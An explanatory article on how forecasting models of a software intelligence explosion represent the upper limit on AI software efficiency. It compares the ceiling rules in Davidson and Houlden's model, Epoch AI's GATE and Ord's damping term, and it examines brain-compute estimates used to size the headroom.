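# Upper limits on AI software efficiency in models of an intelligence explosion

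## What a limit on AI software efficiency is and why models need one

Developers can improve an AI system by giving it more computing power or by finding better ways to use the computing power they already have. The second kind of improvement must eventually stop, because there is some best possible way to use any fixed stock of chips. The upper limit on AI software efficiency is the level at which this improvement stops. Some forecasters call it the "effective limit". It can also be called the ceiling, and the distance up to it from a stated starting point is the headroom.

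The limit on software efficiency matters to forecasters because of a scenario in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI software, so that each improvement helps produce the next. It would matter little if human researchers were going to approach it slowly, over many decades. How far the AI-driven process could go depends on how much more efficient the software can become. Nobody has measured this, and the best-known estimate is a range whose top is ten billion times its bottom.

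### Computation, software and effective compute

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The totals are so large that people write them in powers of ten (1e25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros) and compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse cite estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that OpenAI used 1.9e21 FLOP to train its language model GPT-2 and 2.1e25 FLOP to train GPT-4, a difference of about 4 OOMs.

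That gap is hardware progress. Developers get more computation when they spend more on chips or when chip makers deliver more computation per dollar. AI software is everything else that makes AI better. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) include the network's structure, its training algorithm, the data, fine-tuning (further training for a particular role) and scaffolding (code around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps).

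Much of the literature focuses on training efficiency, which is how little computation it takes to train a system to a given level of capability. For example, Eth and Davidson report an OpenAI analysis of image recognition showing that the computation required to train a system to the same performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019.

Effective compute puts hardware and software on one scale by multiplying physical compute by software efficiency, with the software of some reference year counting as 1. Suppose a laboratory can do a training run of 1e26 FLOP, and its researchers find a method that reaches the old level of capability with half the computation. The laboratory can now build the old system with 5e25 FLOP, or use the full 1e26 FLOP to build a system that would have needed 2e26 FLOP with the old method. The new method therefore doubles the laboratory's effective compute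 on the same chips.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that physical training compute has recently grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year, while training algorithms have become about 3 times as efficient each year. Together, these increase effective training compute more than tenfold a year. By the same accounting, GPT-4 had 5 to 6 orders of magnitude more effective training compute than GPT-2, and about 4 of those came from chips.

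The multiplication is convenient but can mislead. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in a footnote that computation and algorithms complement each other in training, so one cannot simply extrapolate gains in only one of them over many orders of magnitude. A forecast of ten orders of magnitude from software alone, on unchanged chips, is an extrapolation of that kind.

### The feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and could therefore design a still better one. He called the resulting self-feeding process an "intelligence explosion".

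The modern version starts from a narrower kind of system, AI that can fully automate AI research and development, which Eth and Davidson call ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation). In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and his co-author Houlden specify that ASARA replaces each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which increases research labour 900-fold.

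Better AI supplies more research labour, which produces better software, which in turn improves the AI. Davidson and Houlden hold the number of chips constant, including those the AI researchers use for experiments. They call this assumption conservative because in practice a company would keep buying chips. If progress keeps accelerating even with fixed hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

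*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops besides the software loop, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. Training a new leading model takes about three months, while filling data centres with newly designed chips takes many months and building a chip factory takes years. The software loop can therefore repeat several times before either of the others completes one cycle, and during that period the limit on software efficiency is the one that matters.

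A feedback loop does not have to produce explosive growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper office copier, released in 1959. It saved researchers some trips to the library, and presumably some of those researchers worked at Xerox on the next copier. So copiers did help people develop better copiers, but the effect was too small to notice.

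Research labour may not improve every part of "software". On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* objected that much recent progress came from using up a stock of existing text, chiefly the internet, and that more researchers could not find another such stock. Davidson conceded that the neglect of data was among the model's biggest weaknesses. He replied that AI systems would have to produce their own training material, and that material made to teach particular skills might work much better than web pages. This is plausible, but it rests on hope about future data rather than a measured trend.

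### Why the equations run to infinity

Whether the loop accelerates depends on the returns to software R&D, or *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. After full automation, better software counts as more research input. If r is above 1, doubling the input more than doubles software, so the next doubling of input arrives sooner than the last. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant, and if r is below 1, it slows.

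As an invented example, suppose the first doubling of software takes three months, and r is high enough that each doubling takes four fifths as long as the one before. The doublings take 3 months, 2.4, 1.92 and so on, and their total never exceeds 15 months, however many there are. Software is about a thousand times better after 13.4 months and a million times better after 14.8. It passes a trillion about an hour and a half before the 15-month mark, and infinitely many more doublings fit into the time that remains.

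No set of chips could do this. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expresses doubt that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally, and treats it as a sign that the equation stops describing reality at some earlier point. Population models have the same limitation. Exponential growth describes a colony of bacteria well until the dish fills up, so a model of the later hours has to include the dish's limited space.

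The 2026 paper also points out that the standard equations treat improvement as continuous, whereas real AI development goes in rounds of designing a system, training it and using it to develop the next one. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any period, so software cannot reach infinity by a fixed date, however much each round adds. This limit on speed is enough to remove the absurdity, but it doesn't determine where progress ends. If each round still improves software by a fixed percentage, growth settles into a very fast exponential, which has no upper bound.

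To estimate how far a software explosion goes, the modeller therefore needs a limit on the level of software itself. Davidson and Houlden argue that one must exist, because nobody will get the performance of a top human expert out of a pocket calculator. In their model, r falls as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. Software also grows without end in a model with r fixed below 1, but slowly enough that the missing limit matters little over the years a forecaster cares about.

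Davidson and colleagues point out that a higher limit raises the top speed of progress as well as the final level, because accelerating progress has more time to accelerate. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the upper bound on algorithmic efficiency seems "*very* far from current levels". They base this on a rough comparison in which humans learn about 100,000 times more efficiently than large language models, and on a judgement that the best possible algorithms are much more efficient than the brain's. They also suggest that a software feedback loop could add a factor of a million to effective training compute within a decade.

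MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the loop might stop long before the ceiling. They argue that the ceiling is still informative, because someone who thinks the loop is equally likely to stop at any point on the way up should expect it to cover half the distance on average. On that reasoning, each OOM of headroom adds half an OOM to the forecast. This result depends entirely on the assumption that the stopping points are equally likely. If the loop stalls for reasons unrelated to the ceiling, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, raising the ceiling doesn't change how far the loop gets.

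### Downward and upward limits

"The limit on software efficiency" can mean either the least computation that could produce a given capability (the downward limit) or the greatest capability that anyone could get from a given amount of computation (the upward limit). AI developers are making progress in both directions today. According to Eth and Davidson, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly gave users a similar system at lower cost, and companies also use efficiency gains to build more capable systems.

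There is no reason to expect every software improvement to multiply efficiency by the same factor at every scale, and at the bottom of the scale this cannot hold. If it did hold everywhere, a method that cut computation by 90% on a small system would do the same on a huge one. The room downward would then equal the room upward, and the distinction between them would not matter.

Davidson and Houlden state that their estimates of headroom are limits upwards. The downward limits, on how far the computation needed to train an equally capable system can fall, could be much smaller because one soon meets very hard barriers. They note that nobody could train a general AI with the computation that GPT-4 uses in one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. The top of their range is 16 OOMs, and they assume that a developer trains ASARA with 1e28 FLOP. A downward reduction of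 16 OOMs would mean training an equally capable system with 1e12 FLOP. They put the human brain at about 1e15 FLOP/s, so the system would have to learn to do AI research with the computation that a brain performs in a thousandth of a second, which is not credible.

Read upward, the same 16 OOMs mean that a system trained with 1e28 FLOP is as capable as one trained with 1e44 FLOP using the software of ASARA's day. This is less obviously absurd but much harder to check, because no developer will ever carry out the 1e44 run. The figure is meaningful only if the recent relation between effective compute and capability continues across all 16 OOMs, and Davidson and Houlden assume that it roughly does.

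According to Forethought's 2026 paper, even unlimited computation may not let current architectures and training environments succeed at tasks whose answers can't be cleanly and automatically rated. If so, effective compute could grow by many orders of magnitude while some abilities barely improved. A new method that did master those tasks would have no defined value on the effective-compute scale, because no amount of computation would have let the older software match it. The downward limit has a unit that an engineer could measure, but the upward limit, which is the one that matters for an intelligence explosion, has a unit that depends on how far one trusts present methods to scale.

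### One paradigm or every method

Those present methods form a paradigm, a family of techniques that share a basic approach. Today's paradigm is deep learning, in which developers train large neural networks on large datasets by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the network's numbers to reduce its errors. The best efficiency reachable within a paradigm may be lower than the best that any method could reach, so Forethought lists the two limits separately. According to the 2026 paper, even an optimal neural network may fall far short of the best intelligence achievable with the same compute.

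Definitions of AI software usually don't distinguish between existing paradigms and new ones. Eth and Davidson count new paradigms as software, and give the general principle of deep learning as an example. On that definition, the limit should cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

Davidson and Houlden model a narrower case. They assume smooth trends and explicitly leave out two possibilities: that superhuman AI discovers a radical new paradigm, and that the current paradigm stops yielding progress soon after ASARA. They conclude that AI progress averaged over a year will not be 30 times faster than today "absent a major paradigm shift", by which they mean one that brings massive progress without a large increase in effective compute. Their ceiling is on effective compute, so it does not limit the biggest conceivable software improvement.

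This leaves it unclear whether a published ceiling is a limit on all possible methods, which no discovery could exceed, or an extrapolation from deep learning. An extrapolation could be too low, because a different kind of AI might exceed it, or too high, because neural networks might stall many orders of magnitude below it.

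## How takeoff models write the limit into their equations

Modellers write any kind of limit into their equations with a number for the highest level that software can reach and a rule for how progress slows on the way there. The rule can matter as much as the number. For example, if software starts ten OOMs below the ceiling and the feedback loop has the same initial strength in both cases, progress stops accelerating after less than two OOMs under one published rule and after almost nine under another.

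### The law of motion for software

The fullest account of such a rule is in Davidson and Houlden's paper for Forethought. They start from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives technology. Without the constants of proportionality, which only set the starting speed, their version has three equations:

dS/dt ∝ R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

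L ∝ S

S is the level of AI software and dS/dt is the rate at which it improves. R is the research input, which combines cognitive labour (L) with compute for experiments (C). The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts, so twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much. The exponent β is how much harder improvements are to find as software gets better, and α is the weight of labour relative to compute in research. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions correspond to λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25.

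The third equation makes research labour depend on the software itself. In Jones's model the researchers are people, and their number grows independently of their research. After full automation the researchers are AI systems, so software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour on the same chips. C stays constant throughout.

Software counts as "twice as good" here when the developer can run twice as many parallel copies of the AI with the same compute, or when some other improvement speeds up AI progress by as much as doubling the copies would. Davidson and Houlden therefore have to convert gains in capability into an equivalent number of extra workers, and they call the assumptions behind the conversion speculative. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a model which counts only efficiency describes a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion.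 He treats it as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Converting capability gains into workers partly accounts for that possibility, but it requires more guesswork.

Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λα−β)

Whether the growth rate rises or falls now depends on the sign of λα − β. The extra labour from better software raises the growth rate through λα, and the growing difficulty of the work lowers it through β. With the median values, λα is 0.3 and β is 0.25, so the labour effect is slightly larger and the growth rate rises.

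The same result can be written as a rule for how long each doubling takes. Davidson and Houlden define p as λα and the returns to software R&D, r, as λα/β. (They write it r_cog, because it counts only cognitive inputs.) Then:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

When r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the number of parallel researchers doubled overnight, the pace of progress would be multiplied by 2^p. At the median values, r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, the exponent is −0.05 and each doubling takes about 3% less time than the previous one. With p still at 0.3, each doubling takes about 14% less time at r = 3.6, the top of the range, and about 37% more at r = 0.4, the bottom.

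The second equation assumes that labour can always make up for missing compute, although less and less efficiently, so a large enough AI workforce can keep raising the research input on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden flag this as an important assumption. If experiments need a minimum amount of compute that labour cannot replace, research could stall while software was still far below any ceiling.

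### The ceiling rule

Davidson and Houlden keep software from growing without limit by subtracting a fixed amount from r each time software doubles, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at r0 and the ceiling is N doublings away, the amount is r0/N. This makes r fall linearly with the logarithm of software, so r is half its starting value when software is halfway to the ceiling in orders of magnitude.

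At each step, the simulation doubles the software, adds the current doubling time to the clock, calculates the next doubling time from r, and then lowers r by r0/N.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, and their median guess is that ASARA makes software progress 8 times as fast, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. If r0 = 1.2 and software has room for 60 doublings, a number invented for illustration, r falls by 0.02 at each doubling. It reaches 1 after ten doublings, when progress is fastest and a doubling takes a little over 9 days. The 21st doubling takes slightly longer than the first, the 43rd takes more than a year, and the 60th, which would bring software to the ceiling, takes about six billion years.

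So software progress in this model becomes very slow well below the ceiling. The ceiling affects progress mostly through how quickly it reduces returns in the early doublings.

### Where acceleration ends

The point at which progress stops accelerating follows directly from the ceiling rule. Let x be the share of the distance to the ceiling that software has covered, measured in OOMs. Since r falls in a straight line from r0 to zero,

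r = r0 × (1 − x)

Progress accelerates only while r is above 1, which means while

x < 1 − 1/r0

With a headroom of D OOMs, progress accelerates for the first D × (1 − 1/r0) of them. It then slows, but for a while it is still faster than it was at the start. Summing the gains and losses in speed, with the doublings treated as a smooth curve, shows that the pace returns to its initial level when −ln(1 − x) = r0 × x, where x is the fraction of the headroom used.

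| Starting returns (r0) | Share of the distance over which progress accelerates | Share covered when the pace is back to its initial level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% |
| 2.4 | 58% | 88% |
| 3.6 | 72% | 97% |

*Own arithmetic, from the published ceiling rule.*

If r0 is 1 or less, there is no accelerating stretch. Just above 1, small differences in r0 change its length a lot. Raising r0 from 1.2 to 2.4 makes the stretch three and a half times as long, while a further rise to 3.6 lengthens it by only about a quarter.

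The initial speed-up and p do not appear in the formula, so they affect the pace of progress but not the turning point. Davidson and Houlden also consider a variant that accounts for the time needed to train each new AI system. The developer then has to use some of the software gains to shorten training runs, so the pace changes more slowly, whether it is rising or falling. The exponent is still zero when r is 1, so the turning point does not move.

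Raising the ceiling adds a proportional amount of accelerating progress, and the proportion depends on r0. Raising it by six OOMs adds only one OOM of accelerating progress if r0 is 1.2, but more than four if r0 is 3.6. Whether the ceiling is 10 or 16 OOMs away therefore matters much less to someone who thinks the returns barely exceed 1.

The two quantities are not independent, however. To get their median for r, Davidson and Houlden first estimate 1.7 from recent evidence, then lower it because software will have improved further before ASARA arrives. For this adjustment, they assume a ceiling about 10 OOMs away, which makes r fall by 0.17 per OOM. They expect roughly three OOMs of progress by 2030, so they subtract 0.5 and get 1.2. The assumed ceiling therefore lowers the starting value of r, and the simulation then lowers r further.

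Someone who believes in a higher ceiling should also start with a higher r. If the ceiling were 20 OOMs away instead of 10, the deduction would be about 0.25, r0 would be about 1.45, and progress would accelerate over 31% of the distance instead of 17% (own arithmetic). Davidson and Houlden draw r0 and the headroom from separate ranges, so their model omits this connection. However, they remove the deduction in a variant that starts before ASARA, where the median r is again 1.7 and the ceiling is three OOMs further away.

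The straight line has no empirical support. Davidson and Houlden warn that it "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might collapse while software is still far from the ceiling, for instance because many orders of magnitude of improvement require experiments too large for the available chips. Or they might stay near their current value until software is within one order of magnitude of the ceiling.

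Under that second possibility, with r0 = 1.2 and ten OOMs of headroom, progress would accelerate for at least nine OOMs, whereas the straight line allows 1.7. The straight line would allow nine only if the ceiling were 54 OOMs away, which is farther than any plausible revision would put it.

### A brake on the growth rate

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also has a ceiling that takes effect from the start, but it acts on a different quantity. GATE simulates how AI automation would affect the whole economy, including investment, wages and output, and software efficiency is one of its variables. Without a ceiling, the growth rate of software efficiency depends on how much the economy spends on software R&D and on how efficient software already is, much as in Jones's model.

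Epoch AI describe the lack of a ceiling as a major shortcoming of the simple equations. They give physical limits as the reason for bounding hardware, and for software they cite the many standard algorithms whose running time already matches a theoretical minimum. Their remedy is to multiply the growth rate by a factor:

(log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S_0)

S_max is the ceiling and S_0 is the level of software at the start of the simulation. The factor is the share of the distance from S_0 to S_max, measured in OOMs, that is left. It equals 1 at the start and falls to zero at the ceiling. When software has covered a tenth of the distance, it grows 10% more slowly than it would without a ceiling, and at the halfway point it grows 50% more slowly. Users of the simulation can set S_max.

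Because the factor always begins at 1, the amount it slows growth depends on when the simulation starts as well as on where the ceiling is. In a simulation that starts halfway to the ceiling, the factor is 1 at that level, but in one that started at the bottom, it has already fallen to one half. The two simulations agree only if the later one also uses an underlying growth rate lowered to match. Modellers can easily make this adjustment when they have measurements of current growth, but not when the simulation starts at a future milestone.

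GATE's factor looks much like the straight line in Davidson and Houlden's rule, but putting it into their feedback loop shows that the two are not interchangeable. With r0 = 1.2 and p = 0.3, each OOM of better software raises the growth rate by about 12% through the extra research labour. GATE's factor lowers the growth rate by a share that grows as the limit nears, from a tenth when the remaining OOMs fall from ten to nine to a third when they fall from three to two. The gain and the loss are equal when about 8.7 OOMs remain.

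In this hybrid, acceleration ends 8.7 OOMs below the ceiling, however high the ceiling is, whereas under a straight-line decline in r it ends after a fixed fraction of the climb. If the ceiling is 10 OOMs away, progress in the hybrid accelerates for 1.3 OOMs. Raising the ceiling by six OOMs extends the accelerating stretch by six OOMs in the hybrid, but by one under the straight-line decline. If the ceiling is less than 8.7 OOMs away, progress slows from the beginning, even though r starts above 1.

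These numbers show how GATE's ceiling would affect a pure software loop. They are not forecasts from GATE, where software progress depends on R&D spending and not directly on AI labour.

### A brake that waits until the end

A ceiling can also have almost no effect until software is close to it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* takes its example from the mathematics of populations, where biologists make exponential growth level off by subtracting a term for overcrowding. The term is proportional to the square of the population and therefore tiny at first. Ord suggests the same treatment for explosive growth:

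dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

A is the AI's capability, f(A) is the rate at which it would improve without a limit, and K is a large constant. Growth stops when f(A) equals K, so the ceiling on capability is the value of A at which that happens. This value equals K only in special cases.

The braking term reduces the rate of improvement by the fraction f(A)/K. If f(A) is roughly proportional to A, the reduction is one part in ten billion when the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, 1% when it is two away, and 10% when it is one away. For most of the growth in efficiency, a model without the ceiling would therefore produce nearly the same curve.

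We can compare the three rules by giving them the same feedback loop and the same ceiling, ten orders of magnitude above the starting level, and measuring software in units of research labour.

| Starting returns (r0) | r falls in a straight line | Growth rate shrinks with the distance left | Brake proportional to f(A)/K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 OOMs | 1.3 OOMs | 8.7 OOMs |
| 2.4 | 5.8 OOMs | 7.5 OOMs | 9.2 OOMs |
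| 3.6 | 7.2 OOMs | 8.0 OOMs | 9.3 OOMs |

*Length of the accelerating stretch. Own arithmetic, with p = 0.3.*

The choice of rule makes a modest difference when r0 is high, but it changes the accelerating stretch by a factor of five or more when r0 is 1.2, the median that Davidson and Houlden use. At that value, r starts barely above 1, so even a slight decrease makes the loop start slowing down.

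Ord offers the squared term as an analogy and does not claim to have evidence for it. He gives a more general form, f(A) − g(A), where the damping g(A) can be any function that starts near zero and eventually catches up with f(A). He points out that damping could also arise because an AI system has become so large or complex that it is hard to improve further, which could stop progress before the system was close to optimal. A modeller would then set the ceiling at the level where progress stops, regardless of how efficient the best possible algorithm is.

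Ordinary diminishing returns do not produce such a ceiling on their own. In Jones's equation, the difficulty term β makes each improvement harder than the last by a constant proportion at every scale, so growth can become extremely slow but never stops. Ord calls this a by-product of using a simple power law, and notes that more flexible equations can easily produce horizontal limits. This is why Davidson and Houlden's model and GATE both needed a ceiling added explicitly.

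A minimum time for each round of development might also end the acceleration before the ceiling has any effect. Ord considers it plausible that growth would then settle into a fast exponential and only later level off towards the ceiling. In that case, the height of the ceiling would determine how long the exponential phase lasts and where it ends, but not the maximum growth rate.

The early brake would be easier to detect in advance than the late one. If r falls by 0.17 for each OOM of progress, measurements over three or four OOMs could in principle reveal the decline, though existing estimates of r are hardly precise enough. A late brake would not show up in the same data. Steady returns today would be evidence against a straight-line decline towards a nearby ceiling, but they would not rule out a ceiling a few OOMs further up.

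### A limit on research taste

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model that separates research into coding and "research taste", which is skill in choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. In the model's three stages, AI first automates coding, then matches the taste of the best human researchers, and finally improves itself without human help. The last stage ends when AI levels off at "the limits of intelligence".

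Software in this model again follows Jones's equation, but the research input is taste multiplied by the rate at which the company can run experiments. More coding labour helps less and less because compute for experiments runs short. An explosion that continues on the same chips must therefore come mainly from better taste.

The limit on taste is therefore the important one. By default, the model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5. If that factor held at every level, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 45 times as well as a median researcher (own arithmetic), and taste could keep rising without limit. Instead, the model stays close to this exponential around the human range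 but makes taste grow more slowly at high levels. Its limit is thus closer to the late brake than to the straight-line decline in r.

Whether the explosion speeds up depends on how quickly taste improves as the AI gets better, relative to how quickly new ideas get harder to find. To compare these rates, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* leaves the limits of intelligence out of the calculation. Taste alone then produces ever-faster doublings of research speed in 38% of the simulations. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, so progress on fixed chips slows from the start even without a ceiling.

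The justification for leaving the limits out is that they usually have little effect on the time needed to reach superintelligence, although they do slow progress "somewhat". This makes sense because the model defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, in virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a fixed distance above human ability, so if the limits of intelligence are much higher, AI passes the milestone before they matter. The same reasoning would not hold for a forecast of how capable AI eventually becomes, which depends directly on where progress levels off.

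The room left for an explosion also depends on how much software improves before it begins. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a simplified alternative to the AI Futures Model. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, it projects that software will become between a thousand and a hundred million times more efficient (3 to 8 OOMs) by 2035, even without full automation of AI research. If the ceiling were ten OOMs above today's software, the explosion could begin with seven OOMs of room or with only two. Under a straight-line decline, the returns would by then have lost between 30% and 80% of their present value.

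## From today's training runs to human learning

Forecasters who estimate the ceiling use the human brain as a reference point, because people can do AI research and seem to learn with far less computation than AI systems need. In their paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimate that ASARA's training will be about 4 OOMs less efficient than human learning, with a range of 2 to 6, and that human learning is 4 to 10 OOMs below the ceiling. Adding the two ranges gives the 6 to 16 OOMs of headroom in their model.

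The 4 OOMs are the ratio between the 1e28 FLOP they assume a developer will use to train ASARA and the 1e24 FLOP they think a human brain performs while growing up. Neither figure is a measurement, because nobody has trained ASARA and neuroscientists have no way to count a brain's computations.

### Lifetime learning compute

Lifetime learning compute is the brain's computing rate multiplied by the time it spends learning. Davidson and Houlden use 1e15 FLOP/s and 30 years (about 1e9 seconds), which gives 1e24 FLOP. Almost all the uncertainty is in the rate, since using 18 years instead of 30 would lower the total by only 40%, or about a fifth of an OOM.

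The rate comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 1e21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

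Carlsmith relied most on the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's cells closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do. He argues that a model can leave out most processes inside a cell, because a process affects the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. Neurons signal with electrical pulses, or spikes, which reach other neurons at junctions called synapses. The brain has about 1e11 neurons and between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, and Carlsmith estimates that an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses each second.

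In the simplest model, each spike's arrival takes one FLOP, because it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage and a computer can represent that with a single addition. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP in case the real process is more complicated, which gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He separately allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for determining whether it fires, which comes to the same range for 1e11 neurons. The compute needed for learning is harder to estimate. He thinks it plausibly fits within the range too, but lists it as a significant source of uncertainty.

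Many older estimates are higher because they are based on an assumed rate of 10 or even 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith gives more weight to a study of spikes' energy use, which suggests an average below one. If the true average were 10, the top of his range would rise by an OOM.

Carlsmith also checked his range against parts of the brain whose work computers can partly reproduce. His shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), shows that estimates based on the retina vary widely. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and his estimate scales up to between 1e12 and 1e15 calculations per second for the whole brain. Recent neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells scale up to between 1e16 and 1e20 FLOP/s. For the visual cortex, Carlsmith starts from an image classifier that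 needs only about 1e10 FLOP/s to recognise ten images a second, roughly the human pace, though the visual cortex does much more than classify images. He treats the visual cortex comparison as weak evidence that his range isn't much too low, and gives the retinal networks even less weight.

Over a lifetime of 1e9 seconds, a brain running at 1e13 FLOP/s uses 1e22 FLOP, and one running at 1e17 FLOP/s uses 1e26. If ASARA's training takes 1e28 FLOP, that is 6 OOMs more than the low figure and 2 more than the high one. Davidson and Houlden use the same range, but they mean it to cover uncertainty about ASARA's training as well, and uncertainty about the brain alone is enough to produce it. At 1e21 FLOP/s, a lifetime of learning would take 1e30 FLOP, a hundred times more than ASARA's assumed training, so there would be no gap to close.

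Carlsmith lists other published estimates between 1e12 and 1e17 operations per second, but they offer less support than their number suggests, because nearly all of them multiply synapses by firing rates and would share any flaw in that approach. Estimates for emulating a brain in detail are much higher. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus seemed to be that the necessary level of detail would take between 1e18 and 1e25 FLOP/s, or 1e27 to 1e34 FLOP over a lifetime. An emulation may include much biology that doesn't affect performance, but nobody yet knows which parts those are.

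### A FLOP in a brain and a FLOP on a chip

Carlsmith asks how much computing power would be enough for a computer to do the brain's tasks, not how many operations the brain performs. He compares this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows that that number is enough but not that fewer would fail. He also distinguishes his question from asking how many FLOP/s are "equivalent" to the brain, which he thinks could mean at least four different things. Davidson and Houlden nevertheless assume in a footnote that the brain "does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/second".

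If much less than 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, a computer could reproduce a lifetime of human learning with less than 1e24 FLOP, and the gap would be wider than 4 OOMs. Carlsmith finds the case for smaller budgets stronger than the case for larger ones, though he adds that showing that an amount is enough is generally easier than showing that it is necessary.

Assumptions about hardware, by contrast, make the gap look too large. Carlsmith's estimates assume enough memory, and fast enough access to it, to keep every arithmetic unit busy. They also count no computation for a synapse while no spike is arriving, whereas current neural networks often use computation to multiply by zero. A simulation that updated every synapse a thousand times a second would make 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second. Even at one FLOP per update, simulating a lifetime would then take 1e26 to 1e27 FLOP, and the gap would shrink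 to 1 or 2 OOMs.

Carlsmith regards the wasted multiplications as an engineering challenge, and some chip designers are working on hardware that avoids them. That is reasonable for his question, which doesn't depend on any particular machine. But in a software intelligence explosion the chips are fixed, so any reduction in compute has to come from software that runs well on chips built for other methods. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge a related problem: evolution developed the brain's hardware and software together, which won't be possible in their scenario. The 1e24 FLOP is therefore the compute used on close to ideal hardware, and they compare it with a training run on ordinary AI chips.

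### Whether evolution counts as training

The lifetime figure leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of natural selection that shaped the brain a baby starts with, and one could argue that this evolution was the real training run.

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. According to Epoch AI's summary, she treated the brain as a "proof of concept" and proposed six "biological anchors", each a hypothesis about the computation required. The lifetime anchor is the computation that one brain performs while maturing, and the evolution anchor is the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. For the evolution anchor, according to the AI safety organisation CeSIA, Cotra assumed that about 1e21 ancestors were alive at any time, each computing at the rate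 of a nematode worm, and arrived at a median of about 1e41 FLOP. She gave this anchor a weight of 10%.

The two anchors are 17 OOMs apart. If evolution counted as part of human learning, that learning would have taken 13 OOMs more compute than ASARA's assumed training, and comparing AI with the brain would give no reason to expect room for improvement.

The appropriate anchor depends on the question. Cotra asked how much computation developers might need to produce a general intelligence, and she estimated this for the architectures and algorithms of 2020, as Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) note in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Developers who don't know how to build such a system might have to search for it, as evolution did. Davidson and Houlden ask how little computation someone would need to train the system once they had the right algorithm. For that question,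 a human lifetime is the fairer comparison, because it leaves out evolution just as the computation for an AI training run leaves out the decades of research behind it. In their model, the counterpart of evolution is the research process, with its labour and experiments.

The genome can give a child only a small part of the knowledge that an AI system has to learn from data, so inherited knowledge doesn't make it unfair to leave evolution out. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the genome holds at most about 1e9 bits. Even at one bit per synapse, a brain with 1e14 synapses can hold 100,000 times as much, so most of what an adult knows must come from experience. A billion bits could still specify an excellent learning algorithm, which somebody has to find. The amount of search evolution needed therefore suggests how hard it may be to reach the brain's efficiency, but it doesn't cast doubt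 on whether that efficiency is possible.

Training runs since 2020 provide some evidence about the lifetime anchor. Google trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5e24 FLOP, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2e25. Both figures exceed the central estimate of the computation in a human lifetime, but neither model could replace an AI researcher. This is a good reason to think that a gap exists between AI training and human learning. It suggests that the methods of the time needed more than 20 times a lifetime's computation to produce a model that could replace a researcher, but it doesn't show how much more.

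### The size of ASARA's training run

The 1e28 FLOP figure for ASARA is a forecast, and it affects the gap as much as the estimate for the brain does. Davidson and Houlden call their comparison "a very toy calculation". They note that 1e28 FLOP is a tenth of the compute Epoch AI estimates the biggest AI company could use for a training run by the end of the decade.

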